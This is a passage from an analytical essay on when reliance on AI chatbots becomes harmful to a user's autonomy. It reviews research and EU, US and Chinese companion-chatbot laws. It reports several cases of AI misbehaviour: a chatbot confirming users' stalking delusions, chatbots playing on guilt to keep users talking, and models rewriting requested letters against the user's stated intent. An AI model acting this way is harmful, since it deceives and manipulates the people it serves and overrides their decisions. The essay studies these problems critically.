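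The LLM-D12 doesn't assume that dependency is a disorder. The Spanish survey questioned people only once and selected those who used an AI almost daily or already felt dependent on one. It shows that the questions fit together as a scale, but to find out how dependence grows, researchers would have to ask the same people again over months.

### Does persuasion build up?

Neither experiments on single conversations nor the longer studies so far have shown whether a chatbot's influence accumulates or wears off as people get used to it. Kirk and colleagues ran weekly tasks in which the chatbot talked with participants about moral dilemmas or about giving part of a bonus to charity, but they are keeping those results for a separate paper.

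*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how far the conversation had changed their opinion. The paper describes the data, which others could use, but does not analyse whether opinions changed.

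Anyone who does that analysis will have to consider that 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and that those 814 may have been unusually patient or fond of arguing. The researchers also set up the conversations as debates. They gave participants cards suggesting ways to challenge the AI, and told the AI to point out fallacies and never let anyone change the subject. Ruth's conversations are very different, because she asks for advice and usually takes it.

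Participants' responses to two statements are more relevant to her. Before each conversation, they said how far they agreed that they tended to trust language models more than other people, and that "the final word is always mine". Carrillo and colleagues left the second statement out of their combined trust score because it didn't fit statistically with the rest. The data include the individual answers, so a researcher could check whether people became less sure over the four weeks that they had the final word.

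### What a longer study adds to a verdict on one session

Following users over time can show that their first reactions were misleading. In Kirk and colleagues' study, a developer who relied on participants' first-day judgments of which chatbot was more engaging would have overestimated the advantage of the warm ones nearly threefold. A developer who trains a model on ratings of single conversations could make the same mistake.

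Following the same users over time can also reveal effects that one session doesn't produce. After a month with a warm chatbot, people said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, and they believed somewhat more strongly that AI systems are conscious. Kirk and colleagues found neither effect a month after a single session. An evaluator could not have predicted these effects even by reading every transcript from the first day.

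A study that follows the same users over time can also cover the rest of their lives, such as whom they see and whether they can cut down on using the AI. Transcripts include these things only if the user mentions them.

None of this overturns a judgment about a single exchange, such as the one in May when the chatbot played on Ruth's guilt. A worrying trend also doesn't prove that the chatbot did something wrong in any particular exchange. Zhang and colleagues argue that risks may come from patterns of interaction even when the individual exchanges are harmless. That may be true, but they surveyed users and didn't read their conversations, so some of the individual exchanges might have been harmful.

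The longer studies do weaken the idea that consent on the first day covers what follows. Participants in the UK trial knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to do so for a month. They could hardly have agreed to become more attached to something they enjoyed less, because nobody could have told them whether this would happen. Knowing what the chatbot is doesn't seem to give much protection either. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, in which users felt guilt and grief over AI companions they knew were artificial.

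### Lower well-being is not lost autonomy

Most of these studies measure how people feel, but someone can govern her own life and be unhappy. If Ruth had taken the job in the other city against the chatbot's advice, she might have been lonely there and scored worse on every questionnaire, but the decision would still have been her own.

Conversely, Oshana's contented slave would show no problems on a well-being survey. So the lack of effect on psychological health that Kirk and colleagues report doesn't show that the chatbots didn't affect people's autonomy. The small negative associations in the Character.AI study also don't show that anyone lost autonomy.

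Wanting something more while liking it less isn't in itself a loss of autonomy either. A woman training for a marathon may enjoy her runs less each week yet become more determined to finish. On Frankfurt's account, her autonomy depends on whether she endorses that determination. The 23% in the UK trial could include both people who were glad to have grown attached and people who wished they hadn't, and the two ratings don't distinguish between them.

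Low well-being can still be a reason to look more closely. Depression can make it hard to decide anything, and loneliness may leave someone with nobody else to ask, which on Brison's account could directly reduce that person's autonomy. But a researcher has to check for these problems separately, because low well-being doesn't establish either one.

A trial to measure autonomy could ask people to work through a realistic personal decision without AI before the month began, and another after it ended. That would test the skills Meyers describes. The researchers could add the rough version of Christman's test, but they would need records of what each person asked the chatbot during the month.

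## Can conversation records show that reliance has become harmful?

Researchers who run trials have to recruit people and pay them to answer questions, but a chatbot's provider may already have a record of what its users type. These records can cover far more people than any trial, and most of those people were asking about real problems. Ruth's provider could count how often she asked for advice, but it wouldn't know about the evenings when she rang a friend instead.

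In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, a random sample from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used language models to rate and summarise the conversations so they could study patterns without reading users' private messages.

### What counts as disempowerment

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might push her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

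This is close to an individual account of autonomy, because the standard is the user's own values. The researchers don't treat deference as disempowering in itself, and they object to the loss of a skill only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on what matters to her. If someone values deep friendships but her friends live too far away, they don't consider her disempowered as long as she understands her situation and acts on her values. By the same reasoning, Ruth's loss of contact with her two friends counts against the chatbot only if it came from a false belief or went against her values. Brison and Oshana would want to know what options Ruth had left.

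Unlike Frankfurt's account, the definition requires accurate beliefs. If a chatbot wrongly convinced a man that his wife was spying on him, and he wholeheartedly left her, Frankfurt's account would count him as autonomous, but the researchers would call him disempowered.

Transcripts seldom show a person's values. The researchers therefore mostly rated disempowerment *potential*, the risk of a conversation disempowering the user. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes how she understands her illness, which creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses this power.

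A language model rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered distortions of the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four covered *amplifying factors*, which don't disempower anyone by themselves but may make disempowerment more likely.

| Scale | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI goes along with questionable beliefs. | It confirms delusions or makes up information. |
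| Value judgement distortion potential | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong. | The user systematically hands over moral judgement. |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over some significant decisions. | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. |
| Authority projection | The user regularly ranks the AI's judgement above her own. | The user submits to the AI as if to a ruler or a god. |
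| Attachment | The AI takes the place of human relationships. | The user's sense of who she is depends on the AI. |
| Reliance and dependency | The user has difficulty functioning without the AI. | The user can't function without it. |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute distress or going through a major upheaval. | The user is in crisis or in immediate danger. |

Ruth's September conversation about the job would probably get a mild rating for action distortion, because she asked for advice on one decision and kept the final say. The severe description fits her six months of conversations much better, since by then she was asking about her work, her family and the man she was seeing, but she asked about them in separate chats. If she had asked everything in one long chat since March, the same model might well have rated it severe. Her rating therefore depends partly on how often she happened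 to start a new chat.

### How common the severe cases were

A small model first screened out conversations that were very unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones, and left 110,233. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated those. It rated 0.076% of the whole sample, or about one in 1,300, as having severe reality distortion potential. Severe potential for the other two distortions was rarer. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300.

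The problems were more common when people talked about their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health and wellness, had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The 8% isn't comparable to the 0.076%, because it includes moderate cases and all three distortions.

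In some of the severe cases, Claude told people who believed that relatives or government agencies were stalking them that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. The distortion came more often from Claude agreeing too readily with what a user already believed than from invented facts, which were rare. Users then built on that agreement, so the distortion tended to grow as the conversation went on. When people handed decisions or moral judgements to Claude, how much they handed over usually stayed about the same throughout.

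The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. They found that users had adopted and often acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me". Both rates are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may not go back and tell the chatbot. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but this offers little reassurance because a person whose values have shifted may see nothing to complain about.

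How far to trust these figures depends on how accurate the classifier is. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with the classifier's. The two ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. But under the second measure, a moderate conversation rated severe counts as agreement, and an estimate of severe cases depends on telling those two levels apart.

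The researchers also deliberately included many severe cases in the test, so it doesn't show how often the model would raise a false alarm in ordinary use. Real cases are so rare that a false alarm in one of every 5,000 conversations would account for about a quarter of the severe reality distortion reported. The screening model also missed some cases. In a separate check, it wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers present the results as a broad picture, not as precise rates.

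### What users thought of these conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a thumbs-up much less often than average, probably because regret was one of the signs used to identify them.

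A high rating may therefore mean only that the user hasn't noticed a problem, or it may mean that she wanted someone to decide for her and was glad when the chatbot did. The researchers allow for the second possibility, and on Frankfurt's account such a wish could be fully her own. The ratings don't show which is true. They also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left the decision to them.

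The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which predict which reply people would prefer and help to train the chatbot. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgement, then used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Picking from more replies did little to change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. That is a better result than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it means that this preference model wasn't steering Claude away from such replies.

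Among rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been growing more dependent on Claude, but the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. The increase may also have occurred because more vulnerable people started leaving ratings, or because users became more willing to mention their troubles.

### From conversations to users

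Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so the 0.076% is a share of conversations, not the risk for each user.

Suppose someone has 300 conversations with Claude in a year, and each has a 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion potential, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that all 300 avoid it is 0.99924 to the power of 300, or about 0.80. The chance that at least one conversation has severe potential is therefore about 20%.

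The weak assumption is that the conversations are independent. A user who thinks his neighbours are spying on him will probably bring it up again, while one who asks only for recipes may never have a severe case. If 10,000 users had 300 conversations each, about 2,280 of the 3 million conversations would be severe at the reported rate. If the severe cases were independent, about 2,000 people would have at least one. If each affected person had 20, only 114 people would be affected. The study's figure is compatible with either, so it doesn't yield a rate per user.

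If 2,000 people have one or two bad conversations each, an evaluator judging autonomy can learn most of what she needs from those transcripts. But if 114 people each have one every two or three weeks, she should ask what is happening in their lives.

Researchers with the right data can link conversations by user. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, used anonymised internet addresses to group about 140,000 chat sessions into the histories of 7,955 users. This method is rough, because a family may share an address. The researchers studied how people worded their opening requests and didn't look for harm. Most people settled into their own ways of asking within a handful of sessions and largely kept to them, though some experimented again when they switched to a newer model.

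If people form the habit of handing over decisions as quickly as they form habits of wording, an evaluator who compared Ruth's August with her September would see little change and might conclude that nothing had happened. The evaluator would need records from Ruth's first few weeks. But Zhu and colleagues looked only at wording, so their data can't show whether the habit of handing over decisions forms in the same way. Half of their users also had about eight sessions or fewer, far fewer than Ruth would have had by the autumn.

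### Reliance and harm on companion apps

*From Reliance to Overreliance* presents a taxonomy that separates signs of reliance from evidence of harm. It lists 35 kinds of harm and 14 behaviours that may point to emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. A harm counts only if it is connected to the AI in some way. If a user mentions that he is grieving for his father, his grief doesn't count, but his distress when the chatbot ignores the news does.

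The researchers applied this to 114 transcripts that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, after removing those that were purely role-play. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63% of the transcripts and at least one harm in 10.5%. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes behaviours that the researchers say are not problems by themselves. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion, and the most frequent was talking about one's private life.

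Few of the harms concerned autonomy. Of 117 instances, 37 were negative emotions, 19 were dependency, two were loss of autonomy, and two were damage to a user's trust in herself. In one message, a woman who was asking a chatbot about her boyfriend told it that she would hold it responsible if they broke up and everything went badly. She may have been joking. If she meant it, she was treating the chatbot as answerable for her decision, which on Westlund's account is a reason to doubt that the decision was hers.

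These transcripts also give some support to the idea that problems cluster. Five of them contained 61% of all the messages with signs of overreliance, perhaps partly because some transcripts were much longer than others. These behaviours are also milder than severe reality distortion, and they occurred on different apps.

The researchers then tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. For 12 of them, at least one set-up met the threshold for success. No set-up met it for the other two, which were users saying they no longer need to talk to other people and users returning compulsively to the app. The data contained only five instances of the first and one of the second. Both are close to what an evaluator would most like to know about Ruth, but a user can stop needing to talk to other people, or return compulsively to the app, without ever typing that.

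Even the successful detectors might do badly in practice. The researchers tested them on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of the messages in which users defer to the AI and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a test set with 100 such messages and 400 others, it would raise 90 correct flags and 20 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be right. But in the full transcripts, only 87 of 12,726 user messages showed this behaviour. There the detector would raise about 78 correct flags and 632 false ones, so only 11% would be right. Any detector of rare behaviour would have the same problem. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested what share of flags would be right at realistic rates.

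The transcripts also provide little evidence about change over time. Among the 63 people whose data included usable dates, the average history covered three months, but half covered at most two or three hours.

### When the chatbot relies on the user's history

An evaluator may have only one transcript, while the chatbot has months of conversation in memory. *When History Overrides Intent*, by Wei Yang, describes what can go wrong when a chatbot's picture of a user, built from earlier exchanges, overrides her current request. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in".

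In one experiment, six models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive about his decision to remove a senior employee. The executive then changed direction, for example by defending the decision and then asking for an email offering the employee his job back. The models wrote the requested message in 197 of 270 runs, and 71 of those messages contained changes he hadn't asked for, such as an added apology. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages. With the earlier conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45.

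Yang then studied what people do with such messages. In an invented scenario, 360 American adults backed a start-up, later chose to withdraw their money, and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter that put the investment on hold. Forty-five of the 60 sent that letter, and seven sent a real cancellation. Among people whose assistant wrote the letter they asked for, 88% sent a cancellation. Those who got the substitute letter were no more likely than the others to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

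The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies, no real investment was at stake, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves, though they could ask for changes. Of the 45 who sent the substitute, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to put the investment on hold, so some may have changed their minds. The other 11 still said they wanted to cancel. Yang doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

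It is still a reason to read transcripts carefully. Suppose Ruth decides in October to apply for the job after all and asks for a covering letter. The chatbot remembers what she said about her mother and writes a letter saying that Ruth would be interested in future openings, instead of applying for this one. She types "perfect" and sends it. An evaluator who relied on her reaction would record a satisfied user, and would see the mismatch only by comparing the letter with her request.

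Earlier conversations can also show that a chatbot was not interfering with its user. Yang collected a report from a programmer who had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn. Later the programmer asked for complete code anyway, and was delighted when the assistant declined. Someone who read only that last exchange would have thought the assistant was overriding its user.

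### Two scores for Ruth

In *Beyond Feeling Better*, a paper on chatbots for emotional support, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) propose scores that cover more than one conversation. They want researchers to study the whole course of a person's use, including breaks from it and the closure of the service. They coded the titles and abstracts of 91 papers in the field and found none that followed users over time or measured what users could still do for themselves.

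Their dependency score is the share of difficult moments that a person takes to the AI:

dependency = moments taken to the AI ÷ (moments taken to the AI + moments handled alone + moments shared with other people)

Wang and colleagues score a user's autonomy by giving each decision that involves her values three marks, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if she freely asked for the AI's guidance or endorsed it, the second if her own goals shaped what the AI produced, and the third if she evaluated the result before adopting it. They multiply the three marks for each decision, then average the products over all these decisions.

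Suppose Ruth kept a diary in March and September and noted what she did whenever she was upset or worried.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot | 10 | 30 |
| Dealt with it alone | 18 | 6 |
| Talked to someone | 12 | 4 |
| **Dependency score** | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |
| **Autonomy score** | 1 | 1 |

Her dependency score has tripled. Her autonomy score is perfect in both months, because every time she made a decision with the chatbot's help, she asked freely, told it what she wanted and thought about the answer before accepting it. Each decision scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the average is also 1. If she had made eight such decisions in September and accepted the advice on two of them without thinking, her score for that month would have been 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

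The two scores differ for the same reason the two standards do. The autonomy score measures one decision at a time, so it can stay at 1 however many decisions Ruth brings to the chatbot. The dependency score covers a whole month but doesn't measure how well she thought about any of the advice. A dependency score of 0.75 doesn't by itself show a loss of autonomy. Wang and colleagues want evaluators to interpret dependency together with changes in a person's abilities, her ownership of her decisions and her access to human support.

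Very different behaviour can also produce the same score. Ruth's would still be 0.75 in September whether she had dealt with the other ten worries alone or taken them all to other people. On Meyers's account, taking them all to other people would be more worrying, because she might be losing the ability to manage by herself. Brison would probably worry more about Ruth dealing with them alone if it meant that she had nobody left to ask. Ruth's score could even rise without any extra use of the chatbot, if her mother recovered and most of her worries disappeared but she still took ten to the chatbot.

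Ruth's provider couldn't calculate the dependency score from its own records, because they would show her conversations increasing from 10 in March to 30 in September but not the other moments falling from 30 to 10. The autonomy score is easier to estimate from transcripts, although it would be hard for a model to distinguish a reply Ruth had thought about from one she had just thanked the chatbot for. Even recorded approval may not show that someone thought about a reply, since the people who sent the wrong letter in Yang's experiment had clicked to approve it.

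Wang and colleagues also suggest measuring whether a person feels more or less connected to others than when she started, though they note that a fall could be a cause of heavier AI use as well as a result. The user could adjust the limits for all three measures. If the limit for dependency were 0.5, Ruth's September score would be a warning sign, but she could remove the warning by raising the limit to 0.8. Letting her do so respects her choice if she has thought about it, but is less helpful if she raises the limit because she can't face cutting down. The scores are illustrations for now, and researchers still have to check that they measure what they are meant to.

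### What else an evaluator would need to know

Ruth could have these scores whether she could give up the chatbot tomorrow or would struggle without it. To tell which is true, an evaluator would need to know what alternatives she has, what she can do without the chatbot, how easily she could stop using it, and whether she would endorse her pattern of reliance if she saw it.

Transcripts sometimes contain evidence about whether users have alternatives to the AI. In about a quarter of the Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance, users appeared to have no working support from other people, or had rejected it. But Ruth may have a cousin she could call at any time and has never mentioned. The evaluator should ask her whom she would call if the app were down and, ideally, whether that person would answer.

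Her abilities are harder to judge from conversations, because the chatbot is always there to help. A week without it would be more informative. If she makes an ordinary decision about her mother's care as sensibly as she would have in March, the 0.75 reflects a preference. If she puts off every decision until the week is over, it probably reflects something closer to need. She might also be out of practice and recover after a few days, so one bad week shouldn't count for too much.

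The same week would show how hard Ruth finds it to stop. Some people in the Claude study promised "just one more question" and then kept asking the same thing, so even a single transcript can contain evidence of this difficulty. Ruth has never tried to cut down, so her conversations contain no failed attempts. Stopping might be easy for her, or she might have avoided finding out whether it is.

Finally, the evaluator could try the rough version of Christman's test by showing Ruth the two months side by side. The scores alone may mean little to her, so it would be better to include some of what she wrote, such as a March question in which she had already worked out most of the answer and a September one in which she only asked what to do. Someone with an individual account of autonomy could treat her considered answer as close to decisive, while a relational theorist would still ask whether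 she would have the friends and the confidence to live differently if she changed her mind.

To gather all this, the evaluator would have to look closely at Ruth's private life, which she may reasonably refuse. Without this information, the evaluator can say that Ruth relies on the chatbot three times as much as she did in March, but not that her reliance has become harmful.

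## Which standard do laws and AI developers apply?

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules about AI influence without knowing exactly when reliance becomes harmful. Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares China's draft rules for human-like chatbots with the first laws on AI companions in New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool. They let users decide what kind of relationship to have with it and step in only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide. The Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and is meant to protect their relationships with other people.

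This is roughly the difference between the single-exchange standard and the pattern standard. The distinction describes the aims of these rules well, but it is less accurate about what companies have to do. A law can mention dependence but require only a notice on the screen.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and two of the bans, in force since 2 February 2025, concern influence. In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the first ban, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions:

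1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

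All four conditions must hold. The third resembles the single-exchange standard but is more demanding, because the Commission expects a person making an informed decision to understand the AI system's possible effects on her own behaviour, as well as her options and their risks and benefits. Ruth knew her options in September, but she probably didn't know how six months of advice had changed the way she weighs reasons. Her not knowing this doesn't by itself mean the law was broken, because a forbidden technique must have impaired her decision.

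Theorists of manipulation disagree about whether it must be intentional and whether it must be hidden. Under the guidelines, it needn't be either. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require intent, but the Commission says that a system can use manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, for instance because it learned them from its training data or from users' ratings. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider took suitable precautions. This is closer to Klenk's theory, in which carelessness is what matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that recital 29, one of the Act's explanatory notes, extends the ban to influence that a person notices but can't resist. The chatbot's reply when Ruth typed goodnight in May could therefore count, even though she could read every word of it.

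The fourth condition can cover harms that accumulate over time, which Recital 29 mentions. The Commission says that psychological harms in particular may build up without being obvious at first. Its example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour. Authorities can consider the cumulative effect of many actions, and they needn't wait for the harm to happen. Short-lived, reversible effects count for less unless they occur often.

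So one late night in May would not be significant harm. If the chatbot played on Ruth's guilt every night until she was ill from lack of sleep, that might be. But if she came to depend on it only because its advice was fair and sensible, Article 5(1)(a) would not apply, because the chatbot would have used no manipulative technique. The EU considers harm that builds up over months, but it still looks for particular things the system did wrong.

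Authorities normally ask whether a technique would impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects. They can also consider one particular person, which makes sense for a chatbot that adapts to each user. They must ignore harm from causes that the provider neither controlled nor could reasonably have foreseen. For example, the provider isn't to blame if one of Ruth's friends drifted away because of a new baby.

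The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", in the text given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and that distort her behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so it might protect a confused elderly man who understands what he is buying but can't bring himself to refuse. It fits Ruth poorly. She has a home, a job and good health, and if she is vulnerable now, it is because of how she uses the chatbot. The article doesn't list dependence on the product as a vulnerability. The Commission does mention dependence under the first ban, where it describes a chatbot designed to show advertisements that exploit users' emotional dependence and push them into ruinous purchases.

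A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission published the guidelines in draft in February 2025 and adopted them in July, but they are not binding, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025).

### Reminders and crisis protocols in the United States

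American states have mostly regulated companion chatbots through laws written specifically for them. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year. Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws differ a good deal, but they have four aims in common: telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

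California's SB 243 is typical. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*, the operator of a companion chatbot must disclose that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break every three hours and have safeguards against sexually explicit material.

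New York's first law on AI companions, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since November 2025. Operators must tell every user that she is not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs that a user is thinking about suicide or self-harm.

The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* quotes Article 47's definition of a covered system as one "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". Whether a system meets this definition depends partly on whether it remembers earlier sessions, so the test extends beyond a single conversation. But compliance doesn't depend on how any user's relationship with the system is going, so an operator could comply fully even if one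 of its users spoke to nobody else for a year.

The three-hour interval also measures the wrong thing for someone like Ruth. If each of her thirty consultations in September took ten minutes, she would see the notice at the start of each but never the three-hour reminder. A man who talks to an AI companion for four hours every Sunday would see the reminder, even if he spent the rest of the week with friends. Ruth has also known since March what the notice says, and it would be more useful to someone who had begun to lose sight of that.

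The crisis protocols suit their purpose better. If a user writes that she wants to die, the next reply matters enormously, and an evaluator can judge it without knowing how she has spent the past six months. A protocol based only on long-term patterns would take effect too late.

In both states, enforcement comes after the fact, through lawsuits, the attorney general or penalties. The evidence is what the operator displayed, what protocols it had, and how the chatbot replied. Just Security concludes that no American statute protects adults from a product that induces dependence. From January 2027, Oregon and Washington will go further for minors by banning certain tactics, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. The reply Ruth got in May looks much like a message that simulates abandonment, but the bans would not cover her because she is an adult.

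### New York's second law

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a broader New York law for users under 18, which adds Article 48 to the same code and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot may not suggest to minors that it is human or has feelings, or claim a personal relationship with them. It also may not flatter them, offer personal opinions, or encourage them to keep secrets, isolate themselves or avoid asking suitable adults for help. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor complained in a memo about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, so that guilt keeps them talking.

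Most of these prohibitions concern single replies. The law applies to what a chatbot produces "at any point during" an interaction, so a prosecutor could prove a violation from one transcript. A chatbot that told a girl to stop seeing her friends would break the law even if she ignored it. The rule on isolation wouldn't apply if she stopped seeing them because she preferred the chatbot's company and it had never said anything against them.

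One prohibition differs from the others because it removes a condition for a long relationship, whatever the chatbot says in any particular reply. If a minor tells the chatbot about her health or other personal matters in one session, it may not use this information in a later one. But a chatbot that can't use last week's conversation also can't notice that a girl now asks it about every quarrel with her mother. The law also forbids unprompted emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to what the user has typed. This might stop the chatbot from asking the girl how she feels about relying on it so much, although the doctor who follows the process model asks similar questions.

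Companies must also treat a user as a minor until they confirm she is an adult. Brinsa notes that the definition can cover general-purpose assistants, so Ruth's chatbot might not be allowed to remember her troubles between sessions until she proved her age.

El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, and that courts can order a company to delete unlawfully collected data and any models trained on that data. Companies may find it hard to know what to avoid, because the law doesn't define "flattery" or "personal opinions". In Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of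 AI chatbots* quotes the industry group Tech:NYC, which calls the language "vague" and fears that children will lose useful tools.

California added a different kind of duty in September 2026, when it passed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks a model poses to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could in principle check whether children grow more dependent over a school year, as well as whether the right notices appear. Older laws may matter too. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

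### China's rules against inducing dependence

China's rules come closest to applying the pattern standard. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese policy discussions had often cited an American case involving Character.AI, and that a Chinese standards body had already listed addiction to and dependence on human-like AI products as risks in September 2025.

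The rules, translated in full into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. It separately forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence.

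The American laws have no rule like Article 8 for adults. It isn't clear what a regulator would have to prove under that article. On the most natural reading of City-Yuwa's translation, catering to a user must induce dependence and thereby damage the user's relationships. Just Security treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, either of which would be enough. On the first reading, a companion could make a user thoroughly dependent without breaking the rule, as long as the user's relationships weren't damaged.

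The duties are more modest for a user who already seems dependent. If a provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, Article 18 requires it to remind the user prominently, for example in a pop-up window, that an AI wrote what she is reading. Every two hours, it must also remind anyone using the service continuously to watch the time. The provider has to look for a pattern and then disclose a fact about the conversation.

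Such reminders might help some people. Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, quotes the legal scholar Liu Xiaochun, who thinks they are for users who have begun to confuse virtual attachments with real relationships. The Tribune describes an 84-year-old woman in Hubei who spent up to ten hours a day watching videos with an AI character and others, and wrote him love letters by hand. She would get several reminders on such a day. Ruth would get the same notice if her provider thought she was too dependent, but she would presumably close it and keep typing.

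Article 19 deals more directly with a user's choice. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and mustn't obstruct her by prolonging the conversation. This would cover the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. The rule applies to adults as well as children, and a regulator could enforce it from a single transcript.

Providers must carry out a safety assessment when they launch a service or add features, when the service changes substantially, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They send a report to the provincial authorities, who review such reports every year. The assessment must cover how long people use the service and how the provider handles users in crisis, but it has no separate heading for dependence. Length of use is a poor measure of dependence, since people can use a service heavily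 without depending on it.

It would be hard to write a better measure into law at the moment, because the evidence in the International AI Safety Report doesn't establish how much dependence is too much. The report describes mixed evidence on AI companions, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. It also cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and make people accept the tools' output without enough scrutiny.

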